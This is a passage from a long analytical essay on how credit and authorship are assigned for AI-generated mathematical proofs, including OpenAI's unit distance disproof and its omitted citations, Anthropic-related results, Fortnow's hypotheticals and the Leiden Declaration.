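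Gowers's view is probably more radical than the one Harris attributes to him. He expects the "ownership structure" of mathematical results to fade. He suspects that people could get used to thinking of theorems as they think of stars, most of which have no names and none of which need be named after astronomers. In another example, Person A gets a language model to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and Person B digests the solution and explains it so that others can learn from it. Gowers thinks B should get most of the credit, which would be closer to gratitude for a beautiful textbook than to admiration for a discovery.

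This avoids the dispute over AI authors by making discovery matter less. But it is a forecast about a culture that doesn't exist yet, and Gowers says he is not necessarily in a hurry for it to arrive. Hiring committees still reward discoveries, and for as long as ownership matters, Gowers supports efforts to credit ideas that an AI may have used.

Hales doesn't appear to have published his view. The only account of it is Harris's report of a conversation at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July. According to Harris, Hales gave the authorship clause as one of his reasons for not signing, and had the same grounds as Gowers. Since Harris overstated Gowers's position, he may have overstated Hales's too.

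### OpenAI's August statement

OpenAI joined the debate in August with its ten results. In its statement, the company expresses respect for those concerned about AI's impact on mathematics, including the Declaration's signers, but its position conflicts with theirs. It argues that putting a human name on a proof "generated entirely by an AI system" would give readers a false idea of what the system did and of what human intellectual work is.

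This is the argument from truthful attribution. By accepting responsibility for correctness, OpenAI also answers part of the accountability problem. The statement covers proofs that came entirely from the model. People at OpenAI worked with the same model to turn the ten arguments into manuscripts, so the texts are partly human work even if the proofs are not. OpenAI rejects naming humans as authors, but it doesn't ask journals to list the model instead.

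Anthropic mathematician Alpöge described his claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis differently. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, quotes him as saying, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof". Alpöge had guided the work, so the two cases aren't quite parallel, but he still described himself as the discoverer even though the AI did much of the discovering.

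Harris replied to OpenAI within days, quoting another of the Declaration's writers, who called it "very clever and extremely political" for OpenAI's human team to take "all responsibility and no credit". A commenter on Harris's reply argues that whoever takes the blame for a publication's faults should also get the credit for its merits, as has generally been the case in scholarly publishing. On this view, an AI company that wants credit for good outputs should accept liability for bad ones.

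One practical reason to keep credit and blame together is that people who expect praise for a paper and embarrassment if it fails have a strong motive to check it. If a model gets the credit and staff who gain nothing from the paper get the blame, the staff have less reason to volunteer to take responsibility for it.

OpenAI's position weakens that motive less than the slogan suggests. The company gets a great deal of credit when its model proves a theorem, and its reputation would suffer if the proof were wrong. Credit and responsibility are therefore separated for individuals but not for the company. A more serious problem is that OpenAI accepted so little responsibility. Its statement covers correctness, and complete Lean proofs already make errors unlikely. The Declaration and the *Annals* also hold authors responsible for citations, and Scientific American reported within about two weeks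 that experts were frustrated with the academic rigour of the ten papers.

Harris also ran the statement through Pangram, a program for detecting AI-generated text. It classified the sentence rejecting human authorship as AI-written and the sentence about respecting the signers as human-written. Harris has no opinion on how reliable Pangram is. The result hardly matters, because people routinely hold an organization to words that someone else wrote for it, and OpenAI made the rejection of human authorship its position by publishing it, whoever or whatever drafted the sentence.

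### Fortnow's cases

Lance Fortnow ended his May post on authorship with several hypothetical cases, which are useful because each lacks some feature of the unit distance case.

Fortnow describes a case in which a professor and a student write a paper together by email, with equal effort from both. The professor then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back the answers. Fortnow thinks the student should come off the author list, but that it would feel strange to write up the result as a single-author paper.

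Under the accountability argument, the professor is the only author, because the professor can defend the paper, ChatGPT can't, and the student probably can't either. But half of the contributions came from elsewhere, and until the discovery the professor thought they were good enough to earn authorship. The emails haven't changed since then. If such contributions make a person an author, then under the truthfulness argument the professor must at least say where they came from.

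Some of the strangeness probably comes from the student's deception. If the professor had knowingly exchanged the same messages with ChatGPT, a paper under the professor's name with a detailed AI-use declaration would seem fairly ordinary by the standards of 2026 and would satisfy the *Annals*. This supports disclosure as a remedy, though Lazić would still object if the professor had contributed only a prompt.

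Fortnow's other main case is an AI mathematician that takes no prompts, reads papers and occasionally writes one. He says whoever built it is the author. He then asks about a person who tells an ordinary AI agent to go and be a research mathematician, but leaves that question open.

The builder is a plausible author if the system writes one paper a year and the builder studies it. If it writes one every hour, the builder can't check them and can answer for them only as a factory owner answers for the factory's products. Under Tao's standard, none of these papers should appear until somebody can explain them. On the truthfulness argument, the builder is not the author of the system's theorems, just as a teacher is not the author of a former student's thesis. The person who typed one general instruction has an even weaker claim than the builder. Gowers would be content to leave such theorems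 without owners, as long as people organized and explained them.

A reader of Fortnow's blog suggested that the unit distance proof's author should be the person who gave the AI its prompt. Another replied that an AI had written the prompt, so the author would have to be the person who prompted that AI. The reply was a joke, but it is a reasonable objection to treating prompting as authorship. Someone at OpenAI did choose to run a collection of Erdős problems, but choosing problems is closer to setting an exam than to solving it.

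Fortnow also doesn't think an outsider who solves an open problem with a single prompt to a publicly released model needs to add the company as a co-author, because the model has become a tool. The user should just disclose its role. Under this rule, the same model could produce the same proof before and after its release, and the author line would differ only because of the release date. The rule makes more sense as a way to decide who can take responsibility, since after release the company may not even know that the proof exists, but it is hard to defend as a record of who produced the argument.

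### Possible compromises

Another commenter on Silicon Reckoner proposes listing the AI as a co-author with a human. Each human author of an ACM paper already takes responsibility for everything in it, so the human would be responsible for the AI's part too. The ACM could then change its rules to allow an AI co-author that bears no responsibility. Readers would know where the work came from and have someone to hold accountable.

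Listing an AI system as co-author with a human works best when the human also contributed mathematics, as in Fortnow's email case. For the unit distance proof, the human co-author would mainly accept responsibility, and the ACM treats adding someone who hasn't contributed enough as gift authorship. The byline would also need a name for the AI, but OpenAI hasn't publicly named the internal model, and outsiders couldn't consult it. If a model does have a name, citation databases would start building a publication record for a commercial product. Supporters of the Leiden Declaration would reject AI co-authorship anyway, because it gives credit to an automated system.

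A separate line reading "proof generated by" would disrupt existing rules less. The author line would still identify who answers for the paper, and the new line would record the origin of the argument. Medical journals have long discussed a similar division. In 1997 Drummond Rennie and two colleagues proposed replacing authors with contributors, whose individual roles a paper would describe, and guarantors, who would answer for the whole paper.

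Baez (2026), in *The Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematics*, a discussion on a forum for category theorists, describes a paper on dense sphere packings that appeared in June with three human authors. Two of them had got stuck while combining two known methods. The third, inspired by OpenAI's unit distance announcement, independently asked GPT-5.5 Pro to improve one of the methods. According to the paper's statement on AI use, the model proposed the same combination, found the further idea of letting a quantity called the rank grow, and proved a new bound. The authors verified the proof, edited the text with more help from AI, and attached the complete conversation log.

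John Baez, who had urged people to sign the Declaration, was happy with this and thought the authors had followed its suggestions. So at least one supporter accepts human authorship when the paper plainly states that a model found the proof. The log makes that statement much more useful than a typical declaration because readers can judge how much the prompts contributed. For the unit distance proof, OpenAI published the prompt and the model's answer, but only a rewritten version of the chain of thought.

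The authors didn't get everything that authorship usually brings. Before the paper appeared, one of them, a postdoc, told Baez that the result could have helped their career if people had written it, and that they saw no point in submitting it to a journal. The first author used a pseudonym, which the ACM would allow if it had the author's contact details, but an anonymous author has less reputation at stake.

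A longer record could cover more complicated cases. *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026) recommends adding a "contribution and authority trace" to the author list. Someone who built the infrastructure could then get credit without being responsible for the exposition, and someone who contributed the main concept could remain responsible for claims about its significance while others handled the formal checking. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) already has a similar record. Its only author is human and takes full responsibility, and public registers document the proofs, designs and drafts that Claude agents contributed.

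Bibliographies and publication lists usually reproduce only the authors' names, so a reader who sees the paper cited elsewhere doesn't see the declaration that an AI model generated the proof. Stating this on the title page would partly fix the problem. The statement should probably also be part of the paper's catalogue entry, with the model's version and a link to its original output.

In the unit distance manuscript, OpenAI could list the people who verified and edited the proof as guarantors and state that an internal model generated the argument. This would be truthful, and readers would know who had agreed to defend the proof. Under current rules, a journal would still have to decide whether guarantors count as authors.

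## How credit was divided between OpenAI, its staff and outside mathematicians

OpenAI listed only itself as the author of its manuscript and named no guarantors, so readers have to look in other people's writing to find out which employees worked on the unit distance proof.

### What the company name covers

A corporate author line gives readers somewhere to send corrections and credits the result to the organization that trained the model, but it leaves out who ran the model, who first read the answer and who wrote the published text. OpenAI's statement on AI use mentions "internal human researchers and mathematicians" and several outside number theorists, without naming any of them. Elsewhere in the manuscript, the company uses the first person plural, as mathematics papers usually do ("prior to our work"), without identifying the people it refers to.

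In the announcement, OpenAI likewise names Gowers, Shankar, Alon, Bloom and Sawin, all outsiders at the time, but no employees, and signs the page "OpenAI". The company is unlikely to have left out its employees for confidentiality, since Bubeck and Sawhney both discussed the proof with reporters.

In his solo paper, Sawin credits three OpenAI employees, Chen, Sellke and Sawhney, writing, "They showed a lower bound". The companion paper, which he also signed, attributes the theorem to the model. He may not have seen a conflict, because people often credit a discovery to an instrument and to its users interchangeably. Still, someone who reads only one of the papers will get a different idea of who made the discovery, depending on which one they read.

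A week after the announcement, Senger (2026) wrote in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that the conjecture "was recently disproved by artificial intelligence". In the next sentence he credits the explicit exponent to Sawin, who had improved the bound in a signed paper. Senger does not mention OpenAI or its staff in the text when he describes the original proof.

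### Bubeck's objection

On 24 May, Gasarch named Chen, Sellke and Sawhney in a post on Computational Complexity, giving them the same roles that Sawin does. A reader asked who would be so audacious as to list OpenAI as the author, and Gasarch suggested the three as possible alternatives. Bubeck replied that this was wrong because a lot goes into creating a model that can produce such a result, and "singling out humans at the end of the funnel is simply inappropriate".

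Gasarch deferred to Bubeck because Bubeck works on AI at OpenAI. Gasarch added a pointer to the comment but left the three names in his post. Bubeck knows better than Gasarch how much work the model took. But he also has a stake in the answer, and Gasarch has just as much experience deciding who belongs on a paper.

OpenAI's description of the model partly supports Bubeck's argument. The company says the model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics and no added software to search through proof strategies. If so, the design work of a small mathematics team does not explain the result, and most of the relevant human work was in the general training. Chen's known contribution is fairly small by comparison, since an AI system wrote the prompt and the problem was one of a collection. An author line with only these three names would suggest that they had found the proof.

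But because the model is general-purpose, any one employee's link to this theorem is also weaker. Someone who improved the model's coding ability may have helped it reason about number fields, or may have made no difference. Nobody at OpenAI could say which, and the same uncertainty applies to most of the people Bubeck wants to include.

His objection is also to a short list of names, and OpenAI could have printed a long one, as it did for GPT-4.

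### How far the ATLAS comparison goes

Three days later, Fortnow agreed with Bubeck "for this paper" on the blog Computational Complexity. His comparison with the ATLAS Collaboration's Higgs boson paper works in one respect, since no small group could have built either the detector or the model.

The comparison with ATLAS fails mainly because ATLAS publishes its members' names. A physicist on the list can put the Higgs paper on a CV, and a hiring committee can confirm it. Neither Chen nor anyone who trained the model can do this with OpenAI's manuscript. In advising OpenAI to list everyone, Fortnow accepts Bubeck's view of who did the work but doesn't treat the company name alone as enough for a publication.

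ATLAS also requires new members to complete an approved technical task, which takes months, before they join the author list. Most of the people who built and run the Large Hadron Collider, which supplied the particle collisions, are not on the list, and the Higgs paper thanks CERN for operating the machine. So even particle physicists, who are unusually generous with authorship, distinguish between people who made a measurement and people who made it possible. The term "OpenAI-wide" doesn't make this distinction and would literally include the sales staff, though Bubeck presumably didn't mean that.

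Unlike ATLAS, OpenAI sells products under its name, so each citation of "OpenAI" as the author of a famous proof advertises the company.

### The charge of marketing

Several readers of the blog thought the names had been omitted for advertising purposes. One commenter on Fortnow's post called the explanation for the omission an excuse and wrote that the real reason was "purely deceptive marketing pre-IPO". A commenter on Gasarch's post made a similar claim and added that OpenAI was hoping for a trillion-dollar stock market listing later in the year. Another commenter asked for the names of the experts the company had consulted.

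The second commenter complained that the company had put "AI" as the author, which is inaccurate. The commenter also claimed, without evidence, that staff had certainly tuned the system through repeated failed attempts. Another reader replied that the paper includes the exact prompt, which calls for either a proof or a disproof.

The more careful version of the charge is about the overall impression. In June, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reported in the Washington Post that Bubeck described the solution as coming from a general model without human input. (Johnson discloses that the newspaper has a content partnership with OpenAI.) This is consistent with calling the proof a company-wide achievement, because the human work Bubeck has in mind came before the model received the problem. Together, however, the two claims leave no individual employee to credit,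 and they suit a company that wants customers to believe its product can do research by itself.

That is decent evidence that the author line helps OpenAI's marketing, but weak evidence that marketing was the motive. OpenAI discloses in the same manuscript that people edited the text, which it would have had some reason to play down if it were trying to hide them. A company can also name its staff and still credit the model with the discovery. In August, Anthropic published an account of new results by Claude, a by-product of an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. The account names Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman as the employees who examined the work and Eric Easley as the one who worked with Claude on the Lean version, but Claude is still plainly the discoverer. OpenAI could have added three similar sentences in May with almost no downside, and they would have answered most of the critics.

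### What each role usually earns

Mathematicians have no established rules for crediting an AI-generated proof, but they do have customs for crediting most of the separate tasks involved. The middle column below is a rough guide to those customs, which vary between fields and between collaborators.

| Role | What it usually earns | What it earned here |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | A citation in mathematics; often authorship in particle physics | The company's name on the manuscript |
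| Choosing the problem | Thanks, unless the question is new | No named employee; Erdős's name is on the problem |
| Running the model | Thanks, or authorship if the set-up took mathematical ideas | Chen's name in Sawin's paper |
| Checking the proof | Thanks | Sellke's and Sawhney's names in Sawin's paper; for Litt, a signature on the companion paper |
| Rewriting it | Thanks for editing; authorship for a substantial exposition | No names |
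| Simplifying it | A new paper, or an invitation to join the original one | The companion paper |
| Improving the bound | A new paper | Sawin's paper |

The outside mathematicians received about as much credit as is customary, or more. The OpenAI employees who handled the proof fared worse, and the people who rewrote the text fared worst. In many collaborations, turning three dense pages into an 18-page paper with a proper appendix would make someone a co-author. Nobody outside OpenAI knows who did this work or how much of it Codex did.

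It is hardest to judge whether checking a proof merits authorship. Before Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, Nicholas Katz secretly went through it with him but did not become an author. Richard Taylor later helped Wiles repair a gap and became co-author of a second paper. By that standard, Sellke and Sawhney earned thanks rather than authorship, because the model's proof was already valid and needed no repair.

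Formal checking has earned more credit than refereeing. Twelve referees spent about four years on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture without becoming authors, but the people who turned it into a computer-checked proof had produced something new that others could use, and they published it in 2017 under 22 names. Boris Alexeev, who guided the complete Lean version of the unit distance proof, has a similar claim to be an author of that version, though not of the original argument.

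These customs arguably undervalue checking when the proof comes from a machine. Wiles had already spent years testing every step of his proof when Katz read it, whereas Sellke and Sawhney were among the first people to check OpenAI's. They were doing what an author does before showing a proof to anyone, and if they had missed an error, OpenAI would have embarrassed itself in front of other mathematicians. Such checking will also become a larger part of mathematicians' work, and people may avoid it if it never earns them more than a line of thanks.

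Authorship seems like too much credit for reading a correct proof and agreeing with it, but a named acknowledgement would be the minimum. OpenAI thanked nobody by name in its manuscript, so the people who checked the proof received less credit than is usual for that work.

### How the outside mathematicians got their names on the result

The nine outside mathematicians avoided the problem by writing their own paper. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* lists each of them with an email address, and they attribute the theorem to the model just before stating it. They claim credit only for the "human-digested, somewhat simplified, and somewhat generalized" proof that follows.

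The nine had a good precedent in the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted it to a journal, and several teams then published detailed accounts under their own names. Mathematicians credit the theorem to Perelman and still cite the expositions. One team, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu, initially called their paper "A Complete Proof" of the conjecture, but after complaints that this claimed too much, they posted a revised version with Perelman's name in the title. The nine gave little cause for a similar complaint.

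*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* puts a name on each person's comments, and its nine signatories thank Peter Sarnak and Kannan Soundararajan for discussions. In the joint proof, only Sawin's single-prime idea is credited to an individual, so readers can't tell how much of the proof each signatory wrote. Co-authors in mathematics rarely explain who did what, and here that favours people who contributed mainly to the comments.

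The arrangement also gives the nine a share of the citations. Senger cites two works for the disproof, most likely OpenAI's manuscript and the companion paper. Mathematicians who want to learn the argument will probably read the shorter companion paper, and may well cite it alone. The nine could eventually receive more visible credit than OpenAI through citations, even though they have been careful in attributing the proof.

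Sawin doesn't explain why he published the 1.014 bound as sole author. The simplest explanation is that he did the work alone. Making every step explicit was a separate project from explaining why the conjecture is false, and he had the new bound by the time of OpenAI's announcement, which describes his refinement as forthcoming. He gives smaller forms of credit to others who helped. He credits Victor Wang in a footnote for suggesting 2-towers, mentions that Bloom proposed two further questions, and thanks the other companion authors, as well as Bubeck, Sellke and Sawhney, for conversations.

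Fortnow notes that mathematicians often merge two papers when one quickly improves the bound in the other. He didn't expect a merger here and had no idea how to handle the authorship beyond listing "Sawin and OpenAI". That byline would pair a person responsible for every step with a company whose relevant employees are unnamed. Separate papers were easier and let readers see which result is Sawin's.

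Credit for the later improvements was less orderly. Several people posted new exponents on a forum under pseudonyms. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* treats the choice of primes and exponents in Sawin's argument as an integer optimization problem and solves it with standard heuristics. Its author, who is not a specialist in algebraic number theory, first reproduced Sawin's figure as a test. The paper's fourth version notes that the author had by then learned of the forum discussion on the same question. This looks like an honest oversight, but it shows how easily people who post results on a forum can lose credit to a paper.

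### Whether working at OpenAI's invitation affects independence

The best-known assessments of the proof come from people whom OpenAI approached. Scientific American says that OpenAI consulted Litt but that he was not involved with the company. The companion paper's acknowledgements list grants and fellowships from public agencies, universities and foundations, but no money from OpenAI. There is no sign that anyone was paid, but a list of funders isn't quite a declaration of interests, and it would have been useful for the paper to state whether anyone had received payment or free access to models.

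The nine certainly got early access. They could think about a famous result for days, perhaps more than a week, before other mathematicians knew it existed. Litt spent much of a weekend on optimizations and variants, and Sawin had his improved exponent before the public could start. People on the forums began improving on his figure about a day after the proof became public. Sawin's paper is careful and difficult, and he might have been first anyway, but OpenAI's choice of whom to tell gave him a head start that a preprint on an open archive would not have.

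Early access is valuable, so mathematicians who hope to get it again have a mild reason to be polite. The complaints in the companion paper suggest that they were willing to criticize anyway. Wang asks whether mathematicians who post their work freely meant it to help AI companies produce headline results "with significant ensuing financial implications".

The selection of quotations is a more concrete concern because OpenAI controlled it. OpenAI's announcement quotes Bloom's "moderated yes" but stops just before his paragraph about the field's likely disappointment. OpenAI also links to the full paper, so anyone can read the rest. But far more people will have seen the announcement, where the praise carries Bloom's authority, than the paragraph it left out.

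### Whether a released model becomes a tool

Fortnow supports naming the company in the author line only for internal models. He considers a released model a tool and says users should disclose its role. That still gives its makers some credit, as mathematicians do when they cite software.

Practice has mostly followed this rule. The forum contributors who used ChatGPT to raise Sawin's exponent did not list OpenAI as a co-author. A stronger test is Alpöge's work with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster on the equations of fluid flow, which used several models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster calls it a purely personal collaboration without official involvement by either man's employer. If makers of released models were authors, that work would have listed two competing companies as authors, though neither had agreed to appear with the other and perhaps neither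 had read the proof.

However, the rule is hard to reconcile with Fortnow's agreement with Bubeck, because the people who built the model contribute as much to a proof after the model is released as before. After release, the company no longer picks the problem, runs the model, checks the answer or rewrites the text. So the work of people such as Chen, Sellke and Sawhney distinguishes OpenAI in May from the maker of a tool, but they came at the end of the process, and Bubeck didn't want to single them out.

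Outsiders can't examine OpenAI's internal model, so only the company can vouch for how the model produced the proof. That is a stronger reason for OpenAI to answer questions than for it to be credited with the theorem.

It also isn't clear how Fortnow's rule applies to a partly released model such as Mythos, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations but not to the general public. The public could already use Claude Fable 5 when Alpöge used it to find his counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, so by Fortnow's rule the result is his, but he works for the company that made the model. Smithsonian Magazine credits AI with the disproof in its headline and, just below, says that a mathematician used an AI model to find the counterexample.

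### How later AI proofs were signed

Within about a week of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had its own disproof of the unit distance conjecture. A commenter on Fortnow's post joked that "Claude" was now an author, but the paper on Anthropic's website, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, names no person or company as its author. Its byline is even less informative than OpenAI's. Anthropic employees spread the news under their own names on social media. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, the engineer Sholto Douglas described the model's solution as a "cute, simple proof".

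According to The Decoder, separate copies of Claude Code, running Mythos, each worked on the problem, then one copy summarized the approaches and passed them to further copies that worked independently. People designed that procedure, whereas OpenAI says its model had no such scaffolding. The case for naming human contributors is therefore somewhat stronger for Anthropic's proof than for OpenAI's. Anthropic's proof deserves less credit as a discovery, because people already knew the conjecture was false, which Gowers had counted as a valuable hint.

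By contrast, Alpöge announced the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis under his own name and credited Claude's help. By his account, he chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and Claude then did most of the work near the end. He says one of Claude's suggestions, about how long a chain of constructions called theta lifts should be, is the kind that would astonish other mathematicians. His account is more specific than anything OpenAI has said about what its employees contributed in May.

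Alpöge's larger role explains part of the difference. But he was an Anthropic employee using a model that many colleagues had built, so Bubeck could have made the same "openai-wide" objection to him, with Anthropic in place of OpenAI. Alpöge still signed alone, so a company doesn't have to sign as a whole just because many of its employees built the model.

Others have divided the credit for this proof differently. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' statement certifying the result, calls it "Alpöge's proof" and congratulates him. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) puts the model first and devotes a section to how much Alpöge mattered. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) joins the two names with a slash. None of the three credits Anthropic as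 the author.

The people who checked the proof were also credited better than Sellke and Sawhney. Dozens of them compiled the code within a day, and the communities published the certification jointly. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, put his check online under his own name and doesn't claim any part of the proof. He included the scripts and a dated log of each step, with the problems he met, so anyone can repeat the check. He ran it with Claude Code on the university's servers and used a second, independently written checker to go through nearly 1.5 million declarations.

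## Whether the proof credits the earlier mathematics it uses

The unit distance proof uses ideas that other mathematicians published years earlier, and they have a claim to credit too. Papers normally give this credit by citing the earlier work. Wood objects that OpenAI's paper doesn't do this properly.

### Wood's objection

Mathematicians expect authors to cite earlier work whose ideas influenced their own, so not having seen a paper excuses an author for not citing it. When a new argument closely resembles an older one that it doesn't cite, colleagues usually assume the author hadn't seen the older paper. Someone emails the author, who adds a reference in the next version, and there are rarely any hard feelings.

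In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Wood points out that this excuse doesn't fit a language model, which is in some sense "familiar" with all the previous work. She also expects people to write many papers that include ideas an AI suggested. The author of such a paper may never have heard of a source the model trained on, so a missing citation is no longer much evidence that the idea is independent.

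It isn't clear what "familiar" means here. A model may be able to use a paper's main trick without identifying the source, or it may have retained nothing usable from the paper. In *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, Mossel (2026) argues that it is very hard to tell genuine reasoning from unattributed reuse, because outsiders can't inspect a model's training data or the transcripts of its work.

Wood doesn't list the missing sources, though she says the companion paper mentions some of them. OpenAI doesn't say exactly when its editors added references, so the refined file that the nine worked from may have had fewer than the published manuscript. In that case, her complaint could be fair about the refined file but too harsh about the published manuscript.

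### What each text cites

The model's answer has no bibliography, and the prompt didn't ask for one. It names Golod and Shafarevich, Chebotarev, Minkowski and Frattini, but not Erdős, whose grid the proof generalizes. Most of these omissions are harmless, because mathematicians routinely cite classical theorems by name alone. The nine mathematicians do the same with Chebotarev's theorem.

The attribution is less satisfactory for the tower. The model's proof uses "a standard form of the Golod-Shafarevich argument with prescribed splitting", where "prescribed splitting" means that the chosen primes split at every level. The word "standard" makes it clear that the method isn't being presented as new, but a reader can't tell whose method it is.

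OpenAI's editors filled this gap. In Remark 3.1 of the manuscript, they describe the construction as a special case of a method that Farshid Hajir and Christian Maire published in 2001. They add that Hajir, Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna developed the same mechanism further in 2021. Half of the 30 entries in the manuscript's bibliography concern distances, norms and related combinatorics. The other half, which includes eight textbooks, concern number theory and group theory.

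The most important source the companion paper adds is a 2007 paper by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, which OpenAI doesn't cite anywhere. The companion paper also cites work by Hendrik Lenstra in 1986 and by Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman in 1987 that used infinite class field towers to build codes and dense sphere packings.

| Earlier work | Step it bears on | Model's answer | OpenAI's manuscript | Companion paper | Use or resemblance |
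|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's grid | Starting point | No mention | Cites | Cites | Use |
| Golod and Shafarevich | Infinite towers exist | Names | Cites | Cites | Use |
| Shafarevich's relation bound | The tower stays infinite | Names | Cites | Cites | Use |
| Chebotarev's theorem | Finding primes that split | Names | Cites | Names | Use |
| Minkowski's bound | Limiting the class number | Names | Cites textbooks | Cites a different bound | Use |
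| Hajir and Maire | Chosen primes split at every level | No mention | Cites | Cites, in Wang's comments | Same method; source unclear |
| Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna | The same step, in a stronger form | No mention | Cites | Cites | Same method; source unclear |
| Ellenberg and Venkatesh | Pigeonhole argument on ideal classes | No mention | No mention | Cites | Resemblance |
| Lenstra; Litsyn and Tsfasman | Lattices from infinite towers | No mention | No mention | Cites | Resemblance |

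### Which sources the model used

The proof indisputably uses the classical theorems, since the model invokes them by name and the proof fails without them. The evidence that it draws on the grid is nearly as strong, because the rewritten chain of thought starts from the grid.

The source of the model's method for controlling the tower is less clear. Wang writes in the companion paper that the chain of thought "likely indicates" use of the papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, but he doesn't point to a passage. The nine say that number theorists widely use this kind of consequence of Golod and Shafarevich's work, so the model could have learned it from a textbook or any of dozens of other papers. Remark 3.1 describes how the two constructions are related mathematically, but the people who wrote it may have found the connection after the fact, so it doesn't settle the question either.

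Some evidence suggests that the model wasn't working from the 2021 paper. The stronger theorem in that paper would have made the proof easier, and a mathematician consulting the paper would probably have used it. But the model may have been working from the paper and missed the shortcut. The full chain of thought, which OpenAI hasn't released, could show which explanation is right.

The paper by Ellenberg and Venkatesh is the clearest case of earlier work that resembles the proof without evidence that the model used it. They wanted to limit how many ideal classes become trivial when raised to a fixed power ℓ. They took ℓ-th powers of small split primes, used the pigeonhole principle to find two in the same class, and turned the ratio into an element of the number field. The model's proof has the same outline. But Ellenberg and Venkatesh needed only one such element and cared about the exact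 size of its denominator, while the model's proof requires exponentially many, and the size of the denominator doesn't affect whether the conjecture is false. Using the pigeonhole principle on ideal classes is also common enough that a person or a model could arrive at it without this paper. The nine allow for this by attributing the ideas to earlier mathematicians "at least in retrospect".

The omission still matters because the nine call two lemmas the key novelty of the argument, and one of them resembles Ellenberg and Venkatesh's. The nine also trace the underlying idea to Ellenberg, Venkatesh, Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan. Someone who reads only OpenAI's manuscript would think this step was entirely new.

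Wood's complaint is partly right about the published manuscript. OpenAI credits the tower method clearly and by section number, but it leaves out the closest precedent for the pigeonhole step and the earlier uses of towers to build lattices. One added paragraph could easily fix both omissions. The people who prepared the paper are responsible for them, since the model had only answered a question.

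### Wang's question about consent

Wang's question about freely posted papers is more about consent than citation. He raises it as part of what he calls the implicit social contract between mathematicians and AI companies, and uses the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna as his example.

Fortnow writes on Computational Complexity that papers cite the work they rely on and don't make its writers co-authors, which is a reasonable answer to a question about credit. He adds that OpenAI's paper has a "healthy references section". But a paper can only cite work whose influence somebody can identify, and many mathematicians' papers may have made the model better at number theory in ways that nobody can trace. Citation also doesn't answer Wang, because Hajir and his co-authors could be properly cited and still object to how a company used their papers.

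One reply to Wang is that publication has always worked like this. Companies make money from encryption based on theorems of Fermat and Euler, and hardly anyone thinks number theorists should have had a veto. But an AI company copies the papers themselves into a training set, on a scale that most of their authors never considered. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* sides with the authors and calls on mathematical societies to draft licensing agreements that require consent before a paper is used as training data, and publishing contracts that let authors opt out. That could help with future papers, but not with those that companies have already used.

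### The Leiden Declaration's attribution clause

The working group argues that because automated tools are known to be bad at attributing ideas, the people who use them are obliged to make a "proactive effort to find and credit the sources" behind a new result. It recommends that users who can't attribute an idea satisfactorily say so in the publication.

This removes the excuse that Wood describes. Under the ordinary norm, authors who didn't know about a paper have done nothing wrong by not citing it, but the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* also requires them to have looked for earlier work. The working group asks mathematicians who collaborate with industry to meet, at minimum, the standards they would expect of a colleague.

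The clause is hard to apply to an AI-generated proof because it covers the sources that "made a new result possible", and nobody may know which sources did. Ellenberg and Venkatesh's paper might have made the pigeonhole step possible, or it might have played no part. The requirement to admit uncertainty helps here, because OpenAI could have written in May that it didn't know whether the model had drawn on particular papers. Its manuscript contains no such statement, though the Declaration didn't appear until 13 days later.

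### The dispute over OpenAI's ten August results

OpenAI knew about the Declaration when it released ten more results on 1 August. Two days later, Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, posted a complaint about the first result, an upper bound on how densely equal balls can fill a high-dimensional space.

Miller (2026), in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, writes that the result deeply impressed him, but he objects to OpenAI's account of how the ideas came together. Proofs in this area often use Cohn–Elkies functions, which give an upper bound on the density if they satisfy certain conditions. In OpenAI's account, the first new idea is to apply to these functions the Mellin transform, a standard tool for studying how functions behave under rescaling. According to Miller, the same idea appears prominently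 in a 2016 paper of his, which OpenAI didn't cite but surely used in training. He noticed this near the top of the second page and stopped looking soon afterwards.

Miller asks what else could explain the similarity. The model could have rediscovered the idea, since the functions in question depend only on distance from a point and the Mellin transform is a fairly natural thing to try on them. But his complaint doesn't depend on the claim about training, because OpenAI could have found his paper in under a minute either way. When he searched Google for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform", his paper was the first result, though an hour later OpenAI's own posting had overtaken it.

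In his statement, Miller offers two possible explanations, that OpenAI was careless or that its system has absorbed the literature so thoroughly that it can't find the right citations, and says he would like to believe the second. He is harsher in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, where he accuses the company of disregarding earlier work "in a deliberate way" and says that this points to research misconduct. A missing reference is poor evidence of intent, and because anyone could have found the source with the same quick Google search, the omission fits carelessness better than a plan to hide it.

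Accounts also differ on whether the citation was missing. flyingpenguin's *ThanksNOTgiving*, a blog post hostile to OpenAI, reports that the company's paper does cite Miller's 2016 paper once, for a preliminary step. OpenAI may have added the citation after Miller complained, or his complaint may have been only about the account of the ideas. If the citation was there from the start, the charge changes but doesn't disappear, because a paper can cite a source for a minor point and still present its main idea as new.

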